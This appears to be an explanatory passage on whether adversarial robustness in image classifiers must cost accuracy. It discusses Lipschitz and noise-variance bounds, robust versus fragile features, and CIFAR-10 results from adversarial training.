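A function that fits noisy training labels perfectly and changes slowly has a low training loss under attack. But it can't predict the noise in new labels, so its expected error on them is at least the noise variance $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, a Lipschitz constant of $L=1$ and an attack radius of $\rho=0.1$, the gap between training and test loss is at least 0.24 under attack and at least 0.25 without it. The inequality therefore reflects the effect of fitting noise, not extra error caused by requiring robustness.

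They then combine it with bounds on Rademacher complexity and find that $L$ must still grow in proportion to $m^{1/d}$ when they consider all functions of a given smoothness. When they consider only functions with a small loss, the requirement also depends on the size of the attack. This connects the two subjects formally but doesn't yet give a useful estimate of how large an image classifier must be to be robust.

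### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The theorems support different answers because they describe different tasks. A robust classifier must be less accurate if the attacker can reverse features that the most accurate classifier needs. If the attacker can only weaken those features, robustness need not reduce accuracy, though training a robust classifier may take more data and more weights. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one.

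Photographs probably involve a mixture of these cases. People recognise CIFAR-10 objects just as well after changes of 8/255 per pixel, so the visible features that remain must be enough for high accuracy. The fall from 92.20% to 79.57% under adversarial training is therefore hard to attribute to the data alone. One of the robust networks from 2018 and 2019 that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison reached 87.3% ordinary accuracy and 47.0% under attacks of the same size. It did better than the earlier network on both measures, so the earlier network was not at a fixed limit.

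A smaller loss of accuracy may still be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. A classifier that also had to ignore these patterns would lose any accuracy that comes only from them, however much data it had. Most of the measured loss on CIFAR-10 probably comes from limits in data, network size and training, but the last few points of accuracy could depend on features that no robust classifier can use.
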